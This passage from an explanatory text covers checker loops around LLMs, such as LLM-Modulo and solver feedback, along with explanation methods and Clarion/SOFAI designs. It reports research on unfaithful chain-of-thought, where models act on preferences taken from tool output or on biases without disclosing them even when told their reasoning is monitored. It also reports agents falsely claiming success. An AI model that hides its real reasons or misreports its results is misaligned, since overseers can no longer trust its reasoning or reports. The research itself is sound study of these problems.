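A checker that rejects an answer leaves the top level with nothing to give the user. The top level can work out an answer of its own, or it can tell the LLM what was wrong and ask again. The second option turns checking into a loop:

1. The top level prompts the LLM with the task.
2. The LLM proposes an answer, and a translator puts it into the checker's language if necessary.
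3. The checker compares the answer with the specification. If it accepts the answer, the system returns it and stops.
4. If the checker rejects the answer, the top level writes a new prompt that contains the task, the rejected answer and a report of what was wrong.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the checker accepts an answer or the budget of rounds, time or money runs out. In the second case, the system reports that it has no answer.

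The system returns nothing when the budget runs out. This matters because returning its latest attempt would give the user an answer that the checker had just rejected.

### Three meetings in one morning

Suppose an assistant has to fit three one-hour meetings between 9 and 12: a budget review, a board call and a job interview. The budget review must come before the board call, and the board call before the interview. The LLM proposes the interview at 9, the board call at 10 and the budget review at 11, which breaks both rules. The top level sends back the schedule with a message restating both rules. The LLM moves the budget review to 9 and the interview to 11, and the checker accepts the new schedule.

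Now suppose the job candidate has to leave early, so the interview must also come before the budget review. The loop might then go like this:

| Round | 9 | 10 | 11 | Fault reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Budget | Board | Interview | Interview must come before budget |
| 2 | Interview | Budget | Board | Board must come before interview |
| 3 | Board | Interview | Budget | Budget must come before board |
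| 4 | Budget | Board | Interview | Interview must come before budget |

Each repair fixes the reported fault but breaks another rule, and round 4 repeats round 1. Every message is correct, but the checker tests only one schedule at a time, so it can't detect that the task is impossible, and the loop will run until it uses up its budget.

A solver can show from the rules alone that no schedule satisfies them. If *b*, *c* and *i* are the starting times of the budget review, the board call and the interview, the rules require *b* < *c* < *i* < *b*, so the budget review would have to start before itself. Many solvers can also list a set of rules that can't all hold, called an unsatisfiable core. Here the core is the three ordering rules. It doesn't include the limit of 9 to 12, so a longer working day wouldn't help, and the assistant has to ask which ordering rule it may drop.

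With three meetings, the top level could also keep a list of rejected schedules and stop when the list contains all six orders, but ten meetings have more than 3.6 million orders.

The LLM may notice the contradiction itself, but early reasoning models often didn't. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) gave 100 impossible block-stacking problems to o1-preview, the first of OpenAI's reasoning models. It called 27 impossible, returned an empty plan without explanation for 19, and wrote a full plan for the other 54. When the researchers replaced the meaningful names with random strings, it recognized only 16 of the impossible problems and called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

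### An older version of the loop

In 2010, Sébastien Hélie and Sun described a similar loop in people in their Explicit-Implicit Interaction theory of creative problem solving. As Sun summarizes it, explicit processes gather and analyse the information and pass it to the implicit mind, which works on the problem until an idea emerges. Explicit processes then test the idea. If it fails, they send the information back and the cycle starts again.

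Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *New Psychology Theory Enables Computers To Mimic Human Creativity* illustrates the theory with a riddle about a dealer who examines an old coin marked "B.C." and calls the police. A person's first hunch might be that the coin is stolen. Analyzing the story explicitly, the person finds nothing to support this and keeps thinking. The next idea, that something is wrong with the date, holds up under the same analysis, because nobody living before Christ could have dated a coin that way.

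The theory also needs a rule for when an idea is good enough to come out at all. Calic and Hélie (2018), in *Creative Sparks or Paralysis Traps?*, explain the rule used in its computer model. Each idea *i* has a level of support *y*<sub>*i*</sub>, which combines the results of implicit and explicit processing. The model turns support into probabilities:

*P*<sub>*i*</sub> = *e*<sup>*y*<sub>*i*</sub>/α</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *e*<sup>*y*<sub>*j*</sub>/α</sup>

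The model then picks an idea at random according to these probabilities. Its confidence is the highest of these probabilities. If that exceeds a threshold ψ, the model outputs the chosen idea and stops. Otherwise, it runs another round if time remains. The parameter α represents noise, or how widely the model searches its memory.

In Calic and Hélie's example, idea A has support 0.6 and idea B has 0.4. With α = 1, the confidence is 0.55, which is below a threshold of 0.6, so processing continues. With the same support but α = 0.1, the confidence is 0.88 and the model stops. It can also output B with a confidence of 0.88, because it picks B 12% of the time and the confidence is always the probability of the likelier idea.

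Confidence measures how far one idea is ahead of its rivals, not whether it is right. A checker gives the loop a better reason to stop if the top level has a rule that applies. Otherwise, the loop may have to rely on confidence alone, and the threshold is hard to set. A threshold that is too low lets weak ideas through, and one that is too high may keep the process from ever finishing. Calic and Hélie found in simulations that contradictory demands could produce more alternatives, increasing uncertainty and delaying insight.

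### LLM-Modulo and its guarantee

The best-known loop of this kind for LLMs is LLM-Modulo, from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) describe LLMs as a "pseudo System 1", much as Sun does, and put a set of checkers, which they call critics, around the LLM.

Hard critics test whether a plan is correct. One might simulate its actions, and another might add up its costs. Soft critics judge the plan's style or how well it fits the user's preferences, and some of them can be LLMs. Since each critic may need the plan in its own format, an LLM also reformats it. A controller combines the critics' feedback into the next prompt.

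People help build the critics once for each type of problem and fill in missing details once for each problem, but they take no part in the correction loop. Kambhampati and colleagues worry that involving them there would require too much labour and risk the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues. Similarly, a person who keeps prompting a model until its plan is right may be supplying the solution.

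A plan leaves the loop only after every hard critic has accepted it. If the critics are sound and together cover the whole specification, every plan the user receives is correct. Nothing guarantees that the user will receive one. If each proposal had an independent chance *p* of being correct, the chance of success within *k* rounds would be

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With ten rounds, this gives 89% for *p* = 20%, about 10% for *p* = 1%, and 0% for *p* = 0. Real proposals aren't independent, since the LLM sees the feedback and may repeat its mistakes. But the loop still works only if the LLM can come up with the right answer.

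Kambhampati and colleagues used a plan validator to critique an LLM's plans for up to 15 rounds. With this feedback, the LLM solved 82% of block-stacking problems and 70% of delivery problems. It solved only about 10% of the block-stacking problems when the actions had misleading names. The validator and the logic of the puzzles were the same, but the LLM seldom proposed a plausible plan.

The paper also argues that LLMs can't plan by themselves, but later in 2024 Valmeekam and colleagues found that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the standard block problems in one try, compared with 62.6% for the best of the earlier LLMs. The loop doesn't depend on this claim, because a checker is useful as long as the LLM is sometimes wrong.

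### Results and costs from 2024

Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested LLM-Modulo on four kinds of scheduling problem. The travel task asks for a full itinerary with transport, rooms and meals. The trip task asks for an order in which to visit several cities using direct flights. The last two tasks are to meet as many friends as possible in a day and to find a free slot in several calendars. The percentages solved in one try and within ten rounds were:

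| Task | Problems | GPT-4o, one try | GPT-4o, loop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one try | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 180 | 8.3 | 23.9 | 4.4 | 25.0 |
| Trip | 1,600 | 3.4 | 40.0 | 39.4 | 47.0 |
| Friends | 1,000 | 49.1 | 59.8 | 57.1 | 69.5 |
| Calendar | 1,000 | 56.1 | 83.3 | 72.9 | 88.8 |

The loop helped on every task, often even on the hardest problems. GPT-4o solved 50 of the 100 hardest calendar problems in one try and 75 with the loop. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from solving 11 of the 100 hardest friends problems to solving 32. The gains were small on the 200 ten-city trips, where GPT-4o solved none in one try and 6 with the loop.

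The critics were the tests' own scoring programs, so the LLM had up to ten attempts at each problem, with feedback between attempts from the program that would score its answer. Few real tasks come with a complete scoring program. Even in these tests, the guarantee is incomplete. The friends task asks for as many meetings as possible, but its critic, as Gundawar and colleagues describe it, checks only that each meeting is feasible, so a plan to meet just one friend could pass.

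Several partial critics can work better together than any one of them alone. In an earlier trial on the travel task, *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) switched groups of critics on and off. GPT-3.5-Turbo solved none of the 180 problems without critics, 1.1% with a critic for the format, 1.6% with critics for explicit requirements such as the budget, 2.8% with critics for common sense, and 5.0% with all of them. These numbers are very small (5.0% is nine problems), but they are consistent with each critic catching different mistakes.

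Valmeekam and colleagues then tested o1-preview with feedback from the checker. They allowed up to ten rounds but stopped earlier when the gains levelled off or, for the trip-planning problems, when the cost grew too high. The last two columns below are calculated from their totals.

| Task (problems) | Solved, one try | Solved, loop | Total cost, one try | Total cost, loop | Cost per solution, one try | Cost per solution, loop |
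|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long block-stacking plans (110) | 23.6% | 98.2% | $52 | $139 | $2.00 | $1.29 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle (55) | 12.7% | 43.6% | $43 | $203 | $6.13 | $8.47 |
| Graph colouring (50) | 64% | 94% | $27 | $56 | $0.83 | $1.19 |
| Travel (180) | 10% | 65% | $68 | $432 | $3.79 | $3.69 |
| Trips with ten cities (200) | 4% | 15.5% | $131 | $535 | $16.41 | $17.27 |

The loop multiplied the total cost by two to six, but the cost per correct solution changed much less, and it fell for the block-stacking plans. Without a checker, the user also wouldn't know which single-try answers to trust.

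A weak model with many attempts can be cheaper than a strong one with a single attempt. On the calendar task, GPT-4o-mini solved 97% for $2.48 with up to 50 rounds, while o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, solved 94% in one try for $2.70. But on the long block-stacking plans, o1-mini solved only 10% even with the loop, so a cheap model must still be able to find the answer eventually.

Fast Downward, an ordinary planning program, did better than any LLM on the standard block-stacking and delivery problems. It solved every one, taking about an eighth of a second each on a personal computer. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a planner or solver is far more efficient when one can handle the problem. They argue for using the loop on problems that no single solver can express, but for which a designer can still write a separate critic for each requirement.

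### Later loops

The percentages and prices from 2024 are a poor guide to current models, but newer systems show that the loop still helps stronger LLMs. For instance, the repair loop of Amrollahi and colleagues, described above, nearly doubled the share of traffic rules that Claude Opus 4.6 successfully translated in a round trip.

*SokoBench* (2026) returns to Sokoban with newer reasoning models and gives the LLM a different role. People wrote and verified a formal description of the game's moves, so the LLM only has to describe the particular puzzle in the same language. A parser reports any faults it finds in that description, and a planner then finds the shortest solution. After three failures, the system stops and reports the failure to the user. This process was considerably slower than letting the model reason alone. The parser's feedback covers less than the feedback in LLM-Modulo,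 since a well-formed description can still put a box in the wrong square.

Other researchers have tried to work around the shortage of ready-made checkers. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, start with a sample of LLM answers already labelled, for example, "correct" or "incorrect". An LLM writes small Python programs to predict these labels, and a search algorithm looks for a compact set of programs that agrees with the labels. Giving an LLM these programs as a tool raised its accuracy by up to 17 percentage points. *GNNVerifier* (2026) trains a neural network to find faults in plans, using good plans that the researchers deliberately damaged. The network's feedback helped an LLM correct its plans.

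Such checkers can extend the loop to tasks without a written specification. But they aren't sound, so LLM-Modulo's guarantee no longer applies, and each extra round is another chance for the checker to accept a wrong answer.

### How much should the message say?

For the first faulty schedule of the three meetings, the top level could send any of these messages:

| Kind of feedback | Message |
|---|---|
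| Pass or fail | This schedule doesn't work |
| First error | The budget review must come before the board call |
| All errors | The budget review must come before the board call, and the board call before the interview |
| Suggestion | Move the budget review to 9 and the interview to 11 |

To make a suggestion, the checker has to do part of the LLM's work, so it needs its own solver or planner. A list of conflicting constraints describes the task rather than the proposal, so it is mainly useful to someone who can change the task.

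Programmers often use a counterexample, a case where the answer fails, as feedback. If an LLM writes a program to find the largest number in a list, the checker might return the list −3, −1 and the program's wrong answer, 0. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of methods for generating programs, describes loops that use such cases to revise the program until it passes or time runs out. Error messages can also serve as feedback. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) cites a 2023 system that used messages from the proof assistant Isabelle to repair faulty proofs.

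More detailed feedback doesn't always help. On the calendar task with GPT-4o-mini, Gundawar and colleagues found that saying only that a time didn't work gave consistently lower accuracy than listing all the errors, but reporting just the first error worked about as well as listing them all. Including earlier failed schedules in the prompt also helped, up to about ten, but adding the critics' comments on them made no significant difference.

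Changing the LLM's options may be more effective than explaining its mistake. In the travel task, when a critic rejected a room because its minimum stay was longer than the traveler's visit, Gundawar and colleagues deleted the room from the information in later prompts. This raised GPT-4o's success rate from 21.1% to 36.1%, but GPT-4o-mini's only from 12.2% to 12.7%. Asking GPT-4o-mini for several calendar slots at a time raised its success rate after ten rounds from 61.6% to 87.4%, but the checker also had many more candidates to test.

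Much of the benefit seems to come from making more attempts and having a checker that recognizes a good one. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati found something similar with GPT-4 in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (2024), where simply asking again kept most of the gain from more elaborate feedback. Amrollahi and colleagues' repairs with GPT-5.2 also did slightly worse than redoing every translation from scratch. An exact message from the checker should matter more when good answers are rare, because blind retries then seldom find one, but these experiments don't test that case separately.

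### Correction without an outside check

Early attempts to have LLMs review their own answers, which would be much simpler than using a separate checker, had discouraging results. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to look for problems in their answers to reasoning questions and try again. Without outside information, accuracy generally stayed the same or fell. Some earlier studies that reported success had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, which amounts to having a perfect checker.

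Stechly and colleagues asked GPT-4 to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points had the same colour, and then to criticize its own colourings. GPT-4 did worse than with no review because, as Kambhampati and colleagues explain, it rejected some correct colourings and ended with wrong ones. When a program checked the colourings instead, the same process improved the results.

These experiments used models that answered almost at once. The results are weak evidence about reasoning models, which can find and correct mistakes before they answer. In an early comparison, o1-preview scored 23.6% on the long block-stacking plans with whatever reviewing it did on its own, and 98.2% with an outside checker. By 2026 the gap had closed on some tasks. On the law school questions used by Ni and colleagues, Kimi-K2.5 did as well by reasoning in plain language as it did with a solver.

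Evidence about agents is mixed. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) has one LLM criticize another's household plans in a loop, and reports that plain-language criticism catches a high share of the faults without formal logic. A reviewer can catch many faults partly by objecting often, so the share of good steps it rejects also matters. The false reports of success in *From Language to Action* are a reason not to rely on an agent's own judgement.

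Sun's 2025 design includes a form of self-review. After the household agent attempts a task, an LLM looks at the goal, the actions, the resulting situations and any rewards, and writes a reflection. The agent uses this reflection in further attempts until it succeeds or gives up. Sun takes the idea from Reflexion, a 2023 method. In the travel tests, GPT-3.5-Turbo solved no problems with or without Reflexion. Reflexion had done better in simulated households, where, as Kambhampati and colleagues point out, the simulator acts as a checker.

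The source of the reward therefore matters a lot in Sun's design. If the agent comes back without a knife, the failure is observable, and the LLM only has to work out the cause. But Sun also allows another LLM to supply the reward, and suggests that the agent can rehearse a task in its imagination when it can't repeat the task in reality, as with a dinner. If one LLM imagines the dinner and another scores it, peanut sauce may get a high score, and the reflection will have nothing to correct unless the top level applies the allergy rule first.

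## Explaining an answer

When the kitchen assistant rejects a dish, the host may ask why. The host may want a justification, which shows that the answer follows from stated rules and facts, or a causal account of how the LLM produced it.

A correct justification of an LLM's answer may not show what caused the answer. Suppose the host asks whether to serve chicken satay and the LLM answers no. The top level confirms the answer, because satay contains peanuts and Tom, one of the guests, is allergic to them. But the prompt also included the fact that the grill is broken. If the assistant deletes the allergy from the prompt and asks again, the LLM still answers no, but if it deletes the broken grill instead, the LLM answers yes. The LLM evidently answered no because of the grill, but the top level would have given the same justification if the allergy had been the cause.

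The justification is enough for tonight's dinner. The host needs to know the cause to predict what the LLM will do next time, because an LLM that ignores the allergy may recommend a peanut curry cooked on the stove.

Sun (2024), in *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture*, gives transparency and explainability as two reasons for keeping a symbolic system separate from the LLM. Such a system can justify any answer that its rules cover, but its derivation shows how the answer was produced only if the system produced it. *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* uses a rule engine to reach decisions that people must be able to audit, such as who is eligible under a clinical protocol. An LLM extracts the facts from a text and the rule engine draws the conclusion, so only the extraction remains unexplained.

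### From a derivation to a sentence

A rule engine can keep a record of its work. Each time a rule applies, the engine stores the rule, the facts that met its conditions and the conclusion. To explain a conclusion, a program works backwards through this record until it reaches facts that no rule produced:

| Line | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The dinner includes chicken satay | The LLM's proposal |
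| 2 | Chicken satay contains peanuts | Recipe file |
| 3 | Tom is coming to the dinner | Host |
| 4 | Tom is allergic to peanuts | Host |
| 5 | Reject chicken satay | Allergy rule, applied to lines 1 to 4 |

The allergy rule comes with a template sentence: "[Dish] is unsuitable because it contains [ingredient] and [guest] is allergic to it." The program fills in the blanks from lines 1 to 4 without using an LLM.

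With a solver, the explanation can come from the unsatisfiable core, which is the solver's list of conflicting statements. If the LLM grants a refund to the customer who returns opened, working headphones after 20 days, the core contains the refund, the rule that refunds are only for defective goods or unopened goods returned within 30 days, and the facts that the headphones are opened and not defective. The 20 days aren't in the core, so the explanation can leave them out, and the customer learns that returning the headphones sooner wouldn't have helped.

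If the shop doesn't know whether the headphones work, the solver finds two possible situations, one with a refund and one without. Comparing them shows which fact is missing.

A core gives one sufficient reason, and there may be others. If the satay also takes longer than the hour allowed, the solver may report only the peanuts. The host then changes the sauce and gets a second rejection.

### Repairing a written explanation

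Explanations in ordinary prose often skip steps. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, built a system called Explanation-Refiner that looks for the gaps with the proof assistant Isabelle. In one of their examples, a woman is playing the violin, and the conclusion is that a woman is playing an instrument. The explanation has to supply the link, "a violin is an instrument". The system works as follows:

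1. An LLM translates the premise, the conclusion and the explanation into Isabelle's language. Each sentence of the explanation becomes an axiom.
2. Isabelle reports any syntax errors, and the LLM corrects them.
3. The LLM writes a proof of the conclusion, and Isabelle checks it. If the proof succeeds, the explanation is logically valid.
4. If it fails, the LLM receives the first failed step and rewrites the explanation, for example by adding a missing premise. The system allows up to ten rounds.

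*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) presents the same group's successor system, Faithful-Refiner. The system analyses each sentence's grammar before translating it and gives the LLM more help with the proof. It also tests whether the axioms are consistent by trying to derive a contradiction from them.

The tests used 100 problems of each of three kinds: everyday scenes with a one-sentence explanation, science questions that typically need two sentences, and science questions that need up to 16. The percentages of logically valid explanations were:

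| System and LLM | Everyday scenes | Short science | Long science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-Refiner with GPT-4, before repairs | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Explanation-Refiner with GPT-4, after repairs | 84 | 55 | 37 |
| Explanation-Refiner with DeepSeek-V3, after repairs | 69 | 38 | 31 |
| Faithful-Refiner with DeepSeek-V3, after repairs | 95 | 90 | 73 |

The original human-written explanations were better than the low starting figures suggest, because syntax errors in the translation caused many proofs to fail. When GPT-4 replaced Llama 2, an older open model, for the translation step alone, the share of everyday explanations that the system repaired rose from 7% to 65%.

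A logically valid explanation can still be false. Human reviewers found false statements in about 2% of the repaired explanations for the short science questions. One false statement was that all tetrapods have four limbs, but snakes are tetrapods and have none. Faithful-Refiner has an LLM look for such overgeneralizations, but this check is limited by what the LLM knows. Other repaired explanations were valid but trivial because they only repeated the premise and the conclusion.

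For the science questions, the conclusion was always the correct answer, so these results don't show what an LLM does when asked to justify a wrong one. It might complete the argument for serving satay by adding "this sauce contains no peanuts". To guard against this, the top level can require every premise to come from its records, or show the host which premises the LLM added.

Repairs also don't produce a causal account. The LLM rewrites the explanation to fit an answer that is already fixed.

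### Rules that imitate the LLM

Some researchers look for a causal account by fitting explicit rules to an LLM's behaviour. They measure the fit by fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rules give the same output as the LLM:

fidelity = (number of inputs where rules and LLM agree) / (number of inputs)

Accuracy, by contrast, compares the output with the right answer. If an LLM rejects exactly those dishes that have "satay" in their names, the rule "reject anything called satay" has a fidelity of 100%, even though it does not reliably identify dishes that contain peanuts.

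*From Semantics to Symbols* reports in its abstract that CogN-Syn, its system of concepts and logical rules, performs competitively with black-box models. This claim is about performance on the task, not fidelity to a model's answers. On a yes-or-no task, rules and an LLM that are each right 90% of the time could still disagree on as many as 20% of the inputs.

*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) does report fidelity. It extracts rules from LLMs that judge whether text is harmful. The rules have the form "if this concept is present, despite those others". For one LLM, their fidelity ranged from 71% to 98% on seven datasets, compared with 22% to 71% for a rival method. Such figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. If an LLM accepts 95 of 100 dishes, the useless rule "accept everything" has a fidelity of 95%.

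Training a system to match an LLM's verdicts more closely can make its explanations less reliable. In *J-Miner* (2026), a small network identifies which concepts are present in a text, and a fixed rule turns them into a verdict. When the network was trained on the concepts alone, the verdicts matched the original LLM's 91.1% of the time on average over six tasks. Adding the LLM's verdicts to the training raised this to 93.3% but made the network worse at identifying the concepts used to explain each verdict.

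Two different processes can also agree on every tested input, so researchers can intervene inside the LLM to get closer to the cause of its answer. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* first fits rules to behaviour, then disables parts of the network to find neurons that the behaviour depends on. Clarion's extracted rules record which actions succeeded, so they don't show what the LLM's behaviour depends on internally.

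### Does an LLM's written reasoning show what drove its answer?

Before they answer, reasoning models write out a chain of thought that appears to explain what caused the answer. Researchers call the chain of thought faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer.

One way to test a model's explanation is to ask the same question both ways round. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it reasoned that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents, and again answered no. It gave this wrong answer in 63% of 200 tries. Each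 argument looks reasonable alone, but together they suggest that the model was leaning towards "no" before it produced either one.

The team tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of questions. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general bias towards yes or no on that type of question. The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Another possible explanation for the differences is that the wording changed which facts a model recalled, though the team found signs of the bias inside the models before the reasoning began. Low rates are reassuring about this fault, but an LLM could answer consistently and still leave out its real reason.

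Researchers can also plant a cue in the prompt and check whether the LLM mentions it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that three reasoning models described the influence of such cues much more reliably than ordinary models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They point out that their tasks were artificial and measured only one aspect of faithfulness.

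More recent work shows that the source of the cue matters. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a user's preferences, such as political views. The evidence was either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, and it was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails. The team then measured two rates:

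- *F*, the share of answers that followed the preference
- *V*, the share of those answers whose reasoning stated the decision to follow it

The share of all answers that follow the preference but whose reasoning doesn't disclose this is *F*(1 − *V*). If half the answers follow it and the reasoning discloses this in 60% of those cases, the share is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

For all 15 models, *V* was 8 to 77 percentage points lower when the evidence came from a tool, and it was also lower when the model had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably help. So an assistant that looks things up could find the host's enthusiasm for satay in old emails, recommend satay for that reason, and write only about cooking times.

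Sometimes a model's answer is already settled before it writes out its reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) trained probes to predict the final answer from the internal activity of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy recall questions, the probes could detect the answer long before the text revealed it. On hard science questions, the reasoning looked more genuine, and when a model changed course in the text, its internal answer usually shifted somewhere in the same response.

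An incomplete account can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether an LLM's explanation of one answer helps a second model predict the LLM's answer to a related question. The explanations improved the predictions for every LLM tested. The top level can run a similar test. If the LLM's explanation for rejecting a dish is that it contains peanuts, the assistant can ask about the same dish with a different sauce. It can also apply the LLM's stated rule to past cases as explicit knowledge, much as *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) tests whether GPT-4's stated rule reproduces its own classifications.

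### People misreport causes too

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a study of human self-reports, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked.

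In another of their experiments, students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs and instead gave reasons such as liking the box. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements by asking what would plausibly have caused them. They acknowledged that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

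People explain their choices more accurately when the causes are features they are deliberately comparing. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine attributes, then say how much each attribute had mattered. The correlation between these reports and the weights calculated from a person's choices averaged 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another, but 0.57 for films. People also described their own choices more accurately than did observers who had seen every choice.

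The two sets of results are compatible, since Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report an influence accurately when it is noticeable and plausible. Kitchen size is an obvious reason to choose a home, whereas it would be strange to choose stockings for their position on a table.

LLMs show a similar mixture. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained LLMs to make choices according to randomly generated weights and then asked them for the weights. The LLMs reported the weights well, and further training improved their reports. But the models that Gema and colleagues tested were worse at acknowledging influences they had to infer. For both LLMs and people, a plausible reason is weak evidence of the real cause, though this resemblance doesn't show that they explain themselves in the same way.

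### Reporting the verdict

A check covers only the statement that the checker received. If the solver finds a customer's eligibility for a refund undetermined and an LLM then writes "Unfortunately, you don't qualify", the customer gets an unchecked claim. Wang and colleagues found that LLMs often reported a definite verdict after the solver had returned "neutral".

An ordinary program should therefore choose the conclusion from the checker's verdict:

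| Solver's result | Sentence for the customer |
|---|---|
| Follows | Our policy entitles you to a refund. |
| Contradicted | Our policy doesn't allow a refund. |
| Undetermined | We can't decide yet because we don't know whether the headphones work. |
| Unknown | The check didn't finish, so we can't confirm an answer. |

When a check is very reliable, even rare paraphrasing mistakes can cause most of the wrong answers. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 verdicts is wrong and an LLM changes the meaning of 1 in 100 when it rewrites them. About 11 in 1,000 customers will get a wrong answer, ten of them because of the rewriting. An LLM can still add a greeting or advice, as long as the customer can tell which sentence the solver supports. If it rewrites that sentence, the system has to translate the new version and check it again.

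A fixed sentence doesn't protect against an earlier mistranslation. *LeanSide* (2026), which uses Lean to check proofs students write in ordinary language, distinguishes the faithfulness of the translation from the accuracy of the verdict, which is whether it matches an expert's judgement of the student's step. Suppose a student wrongly claims that every prime number is odd, and the translator writes that every odd number is prime. The verdict "incorrect" is accurate, but a counterexample such as 9 would explain a mistake the student never made. If the system displays the translated claim beside the original, the student can spot the mistranslation.

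## When explicit knowledge adds to or replaces the LLM's answer

In its third role, the top level provides its own answer. Sometimes this answer adds to the LLM's. For example, if the LLM's answer is a main course and the recipe file contains a dessert that goes with it, the host can use both. In other cases the two answers conflict, as when the LLM gives a roasting time of 75 minutes for the meat and the oven's manual gives 90.

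Sun wrote in 2025 that explicit knowledge may supplant the LLM's results "when situations call for it". This leaves open which situations those are and how the system would recognize them. A program needs a decision rule with a condition it can test, such as "use the manual's figure whenever the manual covers this cut of meat".

### How Clarion combines two answers

For actions, Clarion makes a random choice. At every step, each level picks an action, and Clarion then picks one of the levels. Wilson, Helie and Sun, in *The Action-Centered Subsystem*, give the probability of following the bottom level as

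*P*<sub>BL</sub> = β<sub>BL</sub> *sr*<sub>BL</sub> / Φ

Here *sr* is a success rate and β is an adjustable weight. Φ is the sum of β × *sr* over the bottom level and the three sets of rules at the top level: those extracted from the bottom level, those that Clarion generated as guesses and tested, and the fixed rules that people supplied. The probability of following each set of rules has the same form, so the four probabilities add up to 1.

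Suppose a single set of rules succeeds 95% of the time and the LLM succeeds 85% of the time. With equal weights, the agent follows the rules with probability 0.95/(0.95 + 0.85), or 53%. It therefore follows the LLM almost half the time and succeeds about 90% of the time overall, compared with 95% if it always followed the rules. For the agent to follow the rules 99% of the time, their weight would have to be about 89 times the LLM's.

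A random choice is reasonable in a model of human behaviour, because people don't always act on the best rule they know. But it is a bad way to apply an allergy rule, since the assistant would serve the satay in almost half of the conflicts. According to Sun and colleagues, Clarion's metacognitive subsystem can select explicit processing, implicit processing or a mixture, so it could avoid this by giving the allergy rule a probability of 1. It would then need a way to decide which rules should always be applied.

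Wilson and colleagues list three other methods from the original Clarion:

- **Combination.** Clarion adds the top level's support for each action to the bottom level's estimate of its value, then makes a random choice that favours high totals. A negative conclusion at the top level can veto an action.
- **Bottom-up rectification.** The top level receives the bottom level's result and corrects it, for example by taking a weighted sum. They expect this mostly in reasoning.
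- **Top-down guidance.** The bottom level receives the top level's result and uses it along with its own knowledge, mostly in skilled performance.

Weighted sums are hard to use with an LLM that returns "serve chicken satay", because it doesn't give a value for every dish it could have named. A veto still works, since it needs only the name of the dish. For actions, Sun's 2025 specification keeps only the random choice, and the top level takes part only if it has relevant knowledge.

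For reasoning, the 2025 version takes the union of the two levels' results. This works well for suggestions. If the recipe file gives risotto and the LLM gives satay and curry, the host gets three ideas. But if the LLM concludes that the satay is safe and the top level concludes that it isn't, the union contains a contradiction.

Sun's specification includes an optional step in which either an LLM or an inference engine integrates the results. An LLM might resolve the contradiction by suggesting a small portion of satay, which neither level proposed and which could still harm the guest. An inference engine can detect the contradiction, but resolving it requires another rule, such as "the host's records take priority over the LLM's claims".

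### How people override their intuitions

Psychology offers several models of override. In the 1980s the physiologist Benjamin Libet found that brain activity leading up to a simple movement began before people reported deciding to move. He suggested that the conscious mind could still veto the movement. A top level built on this model would need only prohibitions, so it could block the satay but couldn't suggest an alternative.

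In Evans's default-interventionist model, explicit reasoning can also intervene with a different answer, so the assistant could replace the satay with risotto. But something has to trigger the intervention. If the trigger is the LLM's low confidence in its answer, confident mistakes will go unchecked.

The continuous interaction in Sun's model can prevent many conflicts, but it takes more computation because both levels run on every problem. It also doesn't determine which answer to use if the levels still produce different answers at the end.

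### SOFAI and the decision to think harder

SOFAI, short for "Slow and Fast AI", is an architecture that researchers at IBM and elsewhere have developed since 2021. Its decision rule determines when to run a second solver. A fast solver, usually one that learns from experience, handles every problem first. A slow solver, usually a symbolic one, runs only when a metacognitive module calls it.

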